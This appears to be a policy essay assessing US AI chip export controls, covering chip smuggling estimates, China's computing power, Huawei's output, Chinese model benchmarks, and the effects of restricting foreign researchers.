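India's history supports both sides of the argument, because it gives India good reason to distrust foreign suppliers and gives suppliers good reason to worry that technology sold for peaceful purposes will be put to other uses. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and approved a weaker one for weather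 forecasting. India then set up a national centre to build its own, and had a working machine by 1991.

India gained access to nuclear trade in 2008, when, after years of negotiation between India and Washington, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual conditions. Large countries with something to offer may get AI chips through similar deals, but smaller ones have much less to bargain with. The best argument for a treaty is that written rights would most help countries that can't negotiate their own exceptions.

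The nuclear treaty is not a very encouraging precedent, though. Its members ended their May 2026 review conference without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Many of the members without nuclear weapons think the five that have them have not kept their promise to disarm.

### Is diversion a good enough reason?

American officials would answer that they restrict sales to these countries because chips are diverted through them. BIS says the five countries it listed in November present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Hendrichs told CNA that in most reported cases over the past two years, chips or computing power had reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia. According to an American indictment described in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), smugglers used hairdryers to move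 serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones had gone to China.

After issuing the rule, the administration blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Weak export-control laws make diversion more likely. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told CNA that Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law and that Thailand has not fully implemented its system. A buyer in either country can send chips abroad with little legal risk.

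This is a good argument against smuggling, but officials often use "diversion" to mean both hiding a server's destination, which was already illegal, and renting chips to ByteDance in Johor, which generally wasn't. Malaysia had no duty to enforce a prohibition that did not yet exist. Trade figures can also mislead. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only about 1 per cent of the chips. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says most of the rest went to other countries without entering Singapore.

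The case is weaker for Brazil, because none of these examples involves it. The United States has also been inconsistent about keeping chips from China. HeadTopics reports, citing figures released by a House committee, that the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and officials can attach conditions to a licence that a smuggler would ignore. Still, a Brazilian university that now has to wait for a licence could reasonably ask why its supercomputer is considered the greater risk.

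The exemption for American companies is also hard to explain by the risk of diversion alone. A company headquartered in the United States can send chips to its own data centre in Thailand without a licence if it files reports, while a Thai company needs a licence. The distinction makes some sense because BIS can punish American owners more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that may have done nothing wrong. BIS could reduce that unfairness by offering the same exemption to any Thai company that accepts the same reporting and inspections.

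## Does a rival lack chips, access or people?

Brazilian universities and Thai data centres now wait for licences so that fewer chips reach China. That makes sense only if Chinese companies need the chips and can't replace them. The same is true of every control in this debate, because a rival loses little when an exporter refuses to sell something the rival can make, get elsewhere or do without.

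The competing views make different predictions about Chinese companies. If China mainly lacks chips, as supporters of ring-fencing believe, its companies should have much less computing power than American ones and be willing to overpay for more. If access matters most, they should be making up for missing chips by renting them abroad or copying American models, and their progress should slow when those routes close. People who would control know-how expect the best Chinese teams to depend on staff who learned the work abroad. Defenders of open research expect those teams to be mostly trained in China and to use published methods.

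### How much computing power does China have?

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

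| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| OpenAI's computing power in 2025 | 1.7 million |
| China's stock at the end of 2025 | about 1.9 million |
| Smuggled part of China's stock | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the OpenAI figure comes from Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. China's total follows from Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of it. If these numbers are right, all of China had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI.

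These figures may be wrong. China's total could be from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, depending on how much smuggling there was. The two Washington think tanks that estimated how much computing China rents abroad also differ by a factor of three on how much it has at home.

Chinese companies may have few chips for reasons other than export controls. By Epoch's estimate, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they might have bought fewer chips anyway. But they still want more chips than they have. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy more than a million H200s.

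Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. China had imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s when the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but then China itself restricted imports of the chip. The Chinese government seems willing to accept some shortage so that Huawei gains customers.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch then lowers that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of diversion has been detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. That guess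 is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives the median of 660,000.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in that total. In one, American prosecutors have indicted employees of Supermicro, a server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that says its business is lawful. Epoch says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

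Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch adapted part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

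Customs records offer a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found a pattern of diversion in just six months of government records, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

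Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement. Without it, China would have had perhaps 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1.9 million. But the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so smuggling has reduced China's shortage without coming close to ending it.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Huawei is increasing production quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. But Huawei's chips are much slower. The Ascend 950DT, one of its newest, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total computing power, Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

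The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use a slower kind. Roughly another third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Chinese factories supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. Epoch thinks Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on those factories alone for this memory. The American control on memory may therefore matter nearly as much as the controls on finished chips.

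Logic chips, which do the calculating, are the next obstacle. Without the most advanced lithography machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and connecting more chips. It can build large systems this way, but they use a lot of power. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The largest American site holds 1.1 million and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Per unit of computing power, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as the American site and cost about two and a half times as much to build.

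*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This must assume much lower production than Epoch does, because on Epoch's figures a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. CFR's point about American sales is more persuasive. It calculates that buying three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By the estimates above, those chips would also more than double China's stock.

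Chinese companies appear able to use domestic chips for serious work. Z.ai (Zhipu) has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre that contains only Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026).

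DeepSeek's order for Huawei 950DTs is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s, yet it would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, not training. Domestic chips are a real substitute, but there are too few of them to meet demand.

### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that in January 2026 leading figures in Chinese AI were still playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States.

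Such statements can be self-serving, since blaming a chip shortage can help an executive excuse a weak product or seek government help. Companies' actions are better evidence. After Z.ai released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their previous daily number. A company that wants to grow doesn't turn away four-fifths of its new customers if it can easily get more chips. But American companies ration too. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 because its chips couldn't keep up with demand.

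### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful public measurements come from CAISI, a Commerce Department centre, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used each model's right and wrong answers to estimate the models' abilities and the difficulty of each question together. By this estimate, DeepSeek's model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.

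A lag measured in months can obscure a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, while DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. On problems from a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a software test that CAISI had never published, they scored 44 and 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or train on them by accident, so the unpublished tests deserve more weight. CAISI is part of the government that imposes the controls, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

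*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) claims that the performance gap has shrunk to about 3 per cent. That figure means little by itself, because China Daily is a state newspaper and even a large difference in ability will show up as only a few points on an easy enough test.

Later Chinese models came closer. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about six months behind overall, and CAISI (2026) found it only about four months behind in cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar trend. It puts recent open models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

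Kimi K3 followed in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. On 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

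Overall rankings show a similar pattern. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chinese developers have kept pace with the leading models, which are improving quickly, but have not caught up with them.

### Why a small gap doesn't show that chip controls failed

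Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. China has many good engineers and several rich technology companies, so with unlimited chips it might have caught up or moved ahead.

It also takes less computing power to follow than to lead. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with half as much computing power as the leader could match a leading model about eight months later. A developer with a seventh as much, roughly the ratio of China's computing power to America's, would need almost two years.

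Chinese developers are closer than that, so they seem to do better than their chips alone would predict. But the calculation is crude. It uses data from before 2024, and it compares whole countries when models come from individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. DeepSeek only has to match the computing power of the teams it competes with, not that of the whole United States. Distillation may explain some of the remaining difference. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately extracting capabilities from American models, though outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

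Current models partly reflect older and leakier controls, because a developer may have trained a model released in 2026 on chips it bought, rented or smuggled a year or more earlier.

A benchmark tests one copy of a model, so a high score doesn't show that a company has enough chips to run many copies. The company may have enough to train an excellent model but not enough to serve it to a hundred million people, or to run thousands of copies for its own research.

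All this makes it hard to prove either that the controls failed or that they worked. If Chinese models fall behind, supporters can credit the controls, and if the models catch up, supporters can say this would have happened sooner without the controls. In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a researcher on Chinese AI describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

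### Chatham House against the Asia Society

Two essays from about the same week in April 2026 read this evidence in opposite ways.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, predicts that export controls alone will "largely fail" to slow China down. It gives three reasons: smugglers get around the controls; developers increasingly improve models with better algorithms rather than more computing power; and countries benefit from AI by using it widely, often in smaller models that don't need the best chips. Its main example of a company that adapted to a shortage is DeepSeek. Chatham House would keep the controls and add limits on cloud computing and on the use of models.

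The essay from the American organisation Asia Society replies to critics such as Triolo, who also works there. It argues that the controls did not push China into making its own chips, because Beijing had been spending heavily on this since 2014, but that they did force Chinese companies to use worse products. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and only about a third as many of the chips work. The essay accepts that Chinese companies build competitive models with little computing power, but argues that they lack the chips to run them for users worldwide. As evidence, it cites Z.ai's limit on sign-ups and DeepSeek's frequent service problems.

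The two essays differ more over the purpose of the controls than over China. Chatham House judges the controls by whether China can build advanced models, which it clearly can. The Asia Society judges them by whether Chinese companies can compete for customers abroad, and the shortage seems to hurt them there. But BIS justified the controls in 2022 by the danger from China's armed forces, not by commercial competition. An army needs far fewer copies of a model than a global business does, so a shortage that leaves Z.ai unable to accept new customers might barely hinder a Chinese military hacker.

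Chinese laboratories are both adapting to the controls and being inhibited by them, so Chatham House goes too far in claiming that they are adapting "rather than being inhibited". A company may write more efficient software because it is short of chips and still do less than it could with more of them. The evidence on prices, smuggling and rationing makes it hard to believe that the controls have had little effect on how much computing power China has, but their effect on its best models is much less clear.

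### DeepSeek and its chips

DeepSeek is a weaker example of success without advanced chips than many people suppose. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that used AI to trade. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that High-Flyer went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, then spent at least about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had that many chips at the time.

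Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1. So DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was partly due to a gap in the early rules. It was also due to skill, since many companies with more chips did worse.

### Where did DeepSeek's researchers learn their work?

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for study or work. Almost a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them returned to China.

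If the United States had refused to admit anyone on the team, it would have affected at most a quarter of them, or about 50 people. Some would have gone to Britain or Singapore instead, and others would have stayed at a good Chinese university. Most of the team never left China, so the control could not have affected them.

But a count of authors gives a team's leader and its newest recruit equal weight. If the few with American experience taught the others, they may have mattered more than their share of the team. The study also covers only one company, DeepSeek, before its V4 model. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, while DeepSeek's Liang studied in Hangzhou. To stop Yang, an American official would have had to guess in about 2015 which of thousands of Chinese students would later start a leading AI company.

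These findings are stronger evidence against restricting foreign students than against controlling experienced staff. We can't tell from somebody's time at an American university whether they learned how to run a large training project at OpenAI. Know-how may also be scarcer in chipmaking than in AI research. SMIC's poor yields are partly due to its machines, but experienced engineers could probably help it get more from them. The US-person rule, which restricts Americans who work in advanced Chinese chip factories, is therefore better targeted than a broad ban on AI students would be.

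### How fast do methods spread?

A Chinese laboratory can learn a published method without hiring an American. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere built on it. American developers can now learn from Chinese work too, since DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models.

Secrecy slows the spread of know-how, but sometimes not by much. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and kept the details of its training private. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably on several tests, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which may have helped. But knowing that an approach works saves a competitor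 a lot of time, and export controls can't hide that once the product is on sale.

Methods can't fully replace chips, because researchers need chips to find new methods. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training. Copying a published idea takes little computing power, but a laboratory with few chips can test fewer ideas of its own. This may be why Chinese developers are good at staying only six or eight months behind the leaders but have found it harder to overtake them.

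### What would settle the argument?

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a chance to test these views. Suppliers don't need a licence for Chinese companies that already rent above the threshold until mid-February 2027, and a large model takes months to train, so little that happens to Chinese models before the middle of 2027 will be due to the rule. Tom's Hardware's warning in late November that they could fall up to nine months behind is a forecast.

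After that, several observations would help:

- If Chinese companies lose rented chips and the lag on unpublished tests grows to a year or more, computing power was holding them back.
- If they lose the chips and the lag stays at six to eight months, they have found a substitute, perhaps Huawei's chips or better methods.
- If the lag stays the same but they raise prices or turn customers away, the rule mainly limits how widely they can offer their models.
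- If the lag grows soon after American developers block distillation, while China's computing power is unchanged, access to models mattered more than chips.
- If teams trained entirely in China do as well as teams with foreign experience and the same number of chips, controls on foreign training have little to offer.

The difficulty is that several things are changing at once. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule also requires factories to get a licence before handing over advanced chips from designers that BIS hasn't approved. This could make it harder for Huawei to get foreign-made parts. Meanwhile, BIS may let more H200s into China, and Huawei is making more of its own chips.

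Comparing Chinese companies with each other would reduce this confusion. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models in Southeast Asia, while Z.ai is moving to domestic chips. If the rule works as BIS intends, ByteDance and Alibaba should lose ground to Z.ai in 2027. If all three fall behind American developers by the same amount, the cause is probably something other than the rule.

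## What do controls on people cost the country that imposes them?

A ban on selling chips to China costs Nvidia some revenue, whereas a country that imposes controls on people loses some of those people and whatever they would have discovered or built there. That loss could be small if the country trains plenty of researchers itself or if the foreigners would have gone home anyway, but neither is true of AI in the United States.

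### Where American AI researchers come from

The most quoted figures come from counting researchers with papers at AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares researchers whose papers were accepted for the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, with those from 2019. It treats these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field and counts the country where they earned their first degree as their country of origin.

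*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives more detail for 2019. *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* (The Asia Business Daily) reports MacroPolo's breakdown of American institutions for 2022.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **All top researchers** | | |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
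| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| **Those at US institutions** | | |
| First degree in the United States | 31% | 37% |
| First degree in China | 27% | 38% |

In 2022, nearly two-thirds of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad, and slightly more had earned it in China than in the United States. India supplied 11 per cent in 2019. MacroPolo says India's share of the world's top researchers has since declined, and that a fifth of top Indian researchers now stay in India, up from almost none.

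A first degree is a rough guide to origin, since someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American. The sample also leaves out engineers who don't publish, and the leading companies publish less than they used to, so the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic could look quite different. The data are also about four years old.

China's share of top researchers rose by 18 percentage points between the two counts, from 29 to 47 per cent, which is an increase of more than 60 per cent. Commentators sometimes misreport these numbers, as ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) does when it writes that the share rose "by 18 percent".

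### Do they stay?

*A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. A *Foreign Policy* article that CSET quotes gives the figure as 91 per cent and puts it in the present tense. But the data stop in 2018, so they do not cover the years when relations between the two countries were at their worst.

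Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions, and looked up where each worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could easily be several points higher or lower, but a mass departure would have shown up.

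The ten who returned are a small group but an important one. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, another also founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

The Hoover Institution (2026) seems to point the other way in an update to its study of DeepSeek's authors, which now covers 356 people. As in the earlier version, most of those with American training had returned to China, however long they had stayed in America, and Hoover concludes that the United States has a retention problem. But the sample can't show that, because it includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and leaves out anyone who stayed for good at a company like Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and followed them over time, which is the right way to measure how many leave.

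In Hoover's new count of DeepSeek's team, 53.5 per cent of those whose careers Hoover could trace had never left Chinese institutions. This contradicts, as Hoover's first count did, Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which describes the team behind the company's breakthrough of January 2025 as "entirely educated in China".

Attracting new people is a bigger worry than keeping those who have already come. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says in its highlights that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. The chapter's only mobility figures are for net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the 89 per cent probably describes that. The American net flow fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, but this doesn't show how far arrivals fell. The same drop would occur if arrivals stayed at 400 while departures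 rose from 75 to 374. The underlying data also cover only talent outside China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the United States.

The conference counts are better evidence that fewer Chinese researchers are coming. The share of top researchers working outside the country of their first degree fell by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, to 42 per cent. American policy is only one possible reason. Ten years ago, a Tsinghua graduate who wanted to work on the best models had to go abroad, but now she can do it in Beijing in her own language. The pandemic also closed borders for much of the period.

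In a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues that closing educational ties weakens the United States more than China. The retention data support that for students. If nine out of ten Chinese doctoral graduates stay, turning away ten students means America loses about nine long-term researchers and avoids training one who would leave. The argument applies less clearly to joint research, where the Chinese partner usually never moves to America.

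### The investigations of 2018

Economists could study joint research with China because the American government made it riskier quite suddenly. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and nine-tenths of the cases concerned China. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in early 2022. Both gave scientists reasons to avoid Chinese colleagues, as a strict licensing rule would, though neither was an export control.

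*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the investigations on American life scientists. It compared 35,140 who had written at least one paper with somebody in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked with foreigners but not with anyone in China. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. The result is the effect of the investigations if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

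The scientists with Chinese co-authors published only about 2 per cent fewer papers in the main medical database than expected from the comparison group, but citations to their work fell by about 10 per cent. They did not make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working more with other countries. The effect was no larger at universities where journalists had reported an investigation than at others, so scientists seem to have changed their behaviour even when neither they nor their colleagues were investigated.

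Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of the two had nearly closed his or her laboratory. Others no longer started projects with Chinese partners, partly because a mistake on a disclosure form now seemed dangerous. As a result, they had lost access to equipment and good students.

The main weakness is that the two groups were already very different before 2019, when the scientists with Chinese partners collected more than three times as many citations as the others. Jia and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups more alike and got nearly the same answer, which lessens the concern. The pandemic is harder to account for, since it especially disrupted work with China. The decline began with papers published in 2019, before the pandemic, but many of the citations to those papers must have come later. The data also can't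 show whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them.

### What the same policies did to Chinese science

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups drawn from 333,173 researchers in China. The first group is 23,662 researchers who relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. The comparison group is 17,858 who relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. The two groups had published at similar rates and in similar fields.

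After 2018 the first group wrote fewer papers with Americans. They found co-authors elsewhere without much trouble, but these were less accomplished. Citations to the group's work fell by 6 per cent, and the number of papers it published in the most cited 5 per cent of journals fell by about 9 per cent. The declines were largest for the strongest researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominate.

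Aghion and colleagues found that when an American co-author drops out, the Chinese authors lose surprisingly much, about four times the American's share of the paper. If one of four authors is American, that share is a quarter, so the loss is about one whole paper, as if most of these papers could not have happened without the American.

Using this ratio, Aghion and colleagues estimate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the China Initiative, instead of 60,000. This estimate is the weakest part of the study because it applies a result for one group of researchers to the whole country. They also left out everyone with both American and European partners, a group that ranks higher on average. They acknowledge that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect. Even if the larger estimate is right, China's output of top papers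 kept rising.

Aghion and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Flynn and others, which found that fewer Chinese students enrolled in American doctoral programmes after the Initiative began. Chinese authors also cited American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. But Chinese researchers who had cited American papers did no worse afterwards than those who had cited British ones.

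The two results are more compatible than they seem. The researchers in Flynn's study could still read American papers and suffered no measurable harm, while those in Aghion's study lost people they had worked with and did suffer. One would expect this difference if the most useful knowledge passes between people who work together, as the Bucy Report claimed in 1976. Defenders of openness have to concede that this is also some evidence that controls on contact can slow a rival. But citing a country's papers is a weak sign of depending on them, so Flynn's result may just reflect a poor measure.

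China's total loss was probably larger than America's. The loss per researcher was about the same on both sides, according to Aghion and colleagues, but about 146,000 researchers in China had American partners in 2018, while 99,000 in America had Chinese ones. China's larger loss is not necessarily a success for controls, because most of this work was in fields such as medicine, chemistry and materials, and losing cancer research, for example, makes neither country safer.

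### How many people left?

Losing scientists matters more than losing citations. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), by Yu Xie and colleagues, combined a survey of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States with data on departures. The overwhelming majority of those surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, but most felt a chilling effect from the threat of investigation. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were especially likely to consider leaving. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, which matters for AI because their departments do the research.

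Xie and colleagues conclude that the China Initiative encouraged scientists to leave. Their survey alone can't establish this, since many people who think about leaving never go, and frightened people may be more likely to answer. They also mention a fall in applications to the National Science Foundation between 2011 and 2020, but this isn't good evidence because the policy only began in 2018. Jia and colleagues found some signs that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the country, but the share who moved was small.

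Fear was widespread, yet 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 AI researchers stayed. AI may be an exception, because American companies pay AI researchers extremely well and have the most chips. A biologist with a federal grant has less reason to stay. If so, surveys of scientists in general will overstate how many AI researchers a new rule would drive out, at least while American companies stay ahead.

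### Jobs that move abroad

A company that can't bring an engineer to California may hire her somewhere else. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, by the University of Pennsylvania economist Britta Glennon, examines how multinational companies responded when the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on these visas expanded employment at their foreign branches more than companies that had not, particularly in Canada, India and China.

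The main difficulty is that companies that hire many immigrants differ in other ways from those that don't. Software firms, for instance, might have expanded in India anyway. The study also covers a period before modern AI, and most of the workers were not researchers.

An export control would work somewhat differently from a visa limit. If an American company moves a Chinese engineer's job to Toronto, showing her controlled US technology there is still a deemed reexport and may still need a licence. The company gains nothing by the move as long as she works on that technology. But she may help the Toronto office develop something new, which American law may not cover at all. The United States would then have lost both the engineer and control over what she makes.

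### Qian Xuesen

People who argue about these costs nearly always mention Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen). He came to the United States from China in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and advised the American armed forces during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of Communist ties. When he tried to leave, officials detained him and then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They then let him go to China, where he led missile development.

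Qian's story is vivid but proves very little. People remember it because the outcome was so bad for the United States, and they forget the suspected scientists who left and achieved little. China might also have built its missiles without him, perhaps some years later, since it had Soviet help and other engineers with foreign training. A supporter of strict controls can point to Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The two cases show that both trusting and distrusting a foreign scientist can go badly wrong, but not how often either happens.

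### What would a rule have to prevent?

A rough calculation helps to show what one would need to know. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose American AI employers would normally recruit 1,000 researchers from China every year. A new rule makes these researchers wait months for approval and limits what they may work on, so 10 per cent go elsewhere. Suppose each researcher lost would have been worth $5 million to the country over a career, beyond her salary and what a replacement would contribute. The rule then costs the country $500 million a year.

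In return it stops two thefts of trade secrets a year. It breaks even if each theft would have done $250 million of harm.

| Harm from each theft | Gain from stopping two | Cost of lost recruits | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | $500 million | –$400 million |
| $250 million | $500 million | $500 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | +$1.5 billion |

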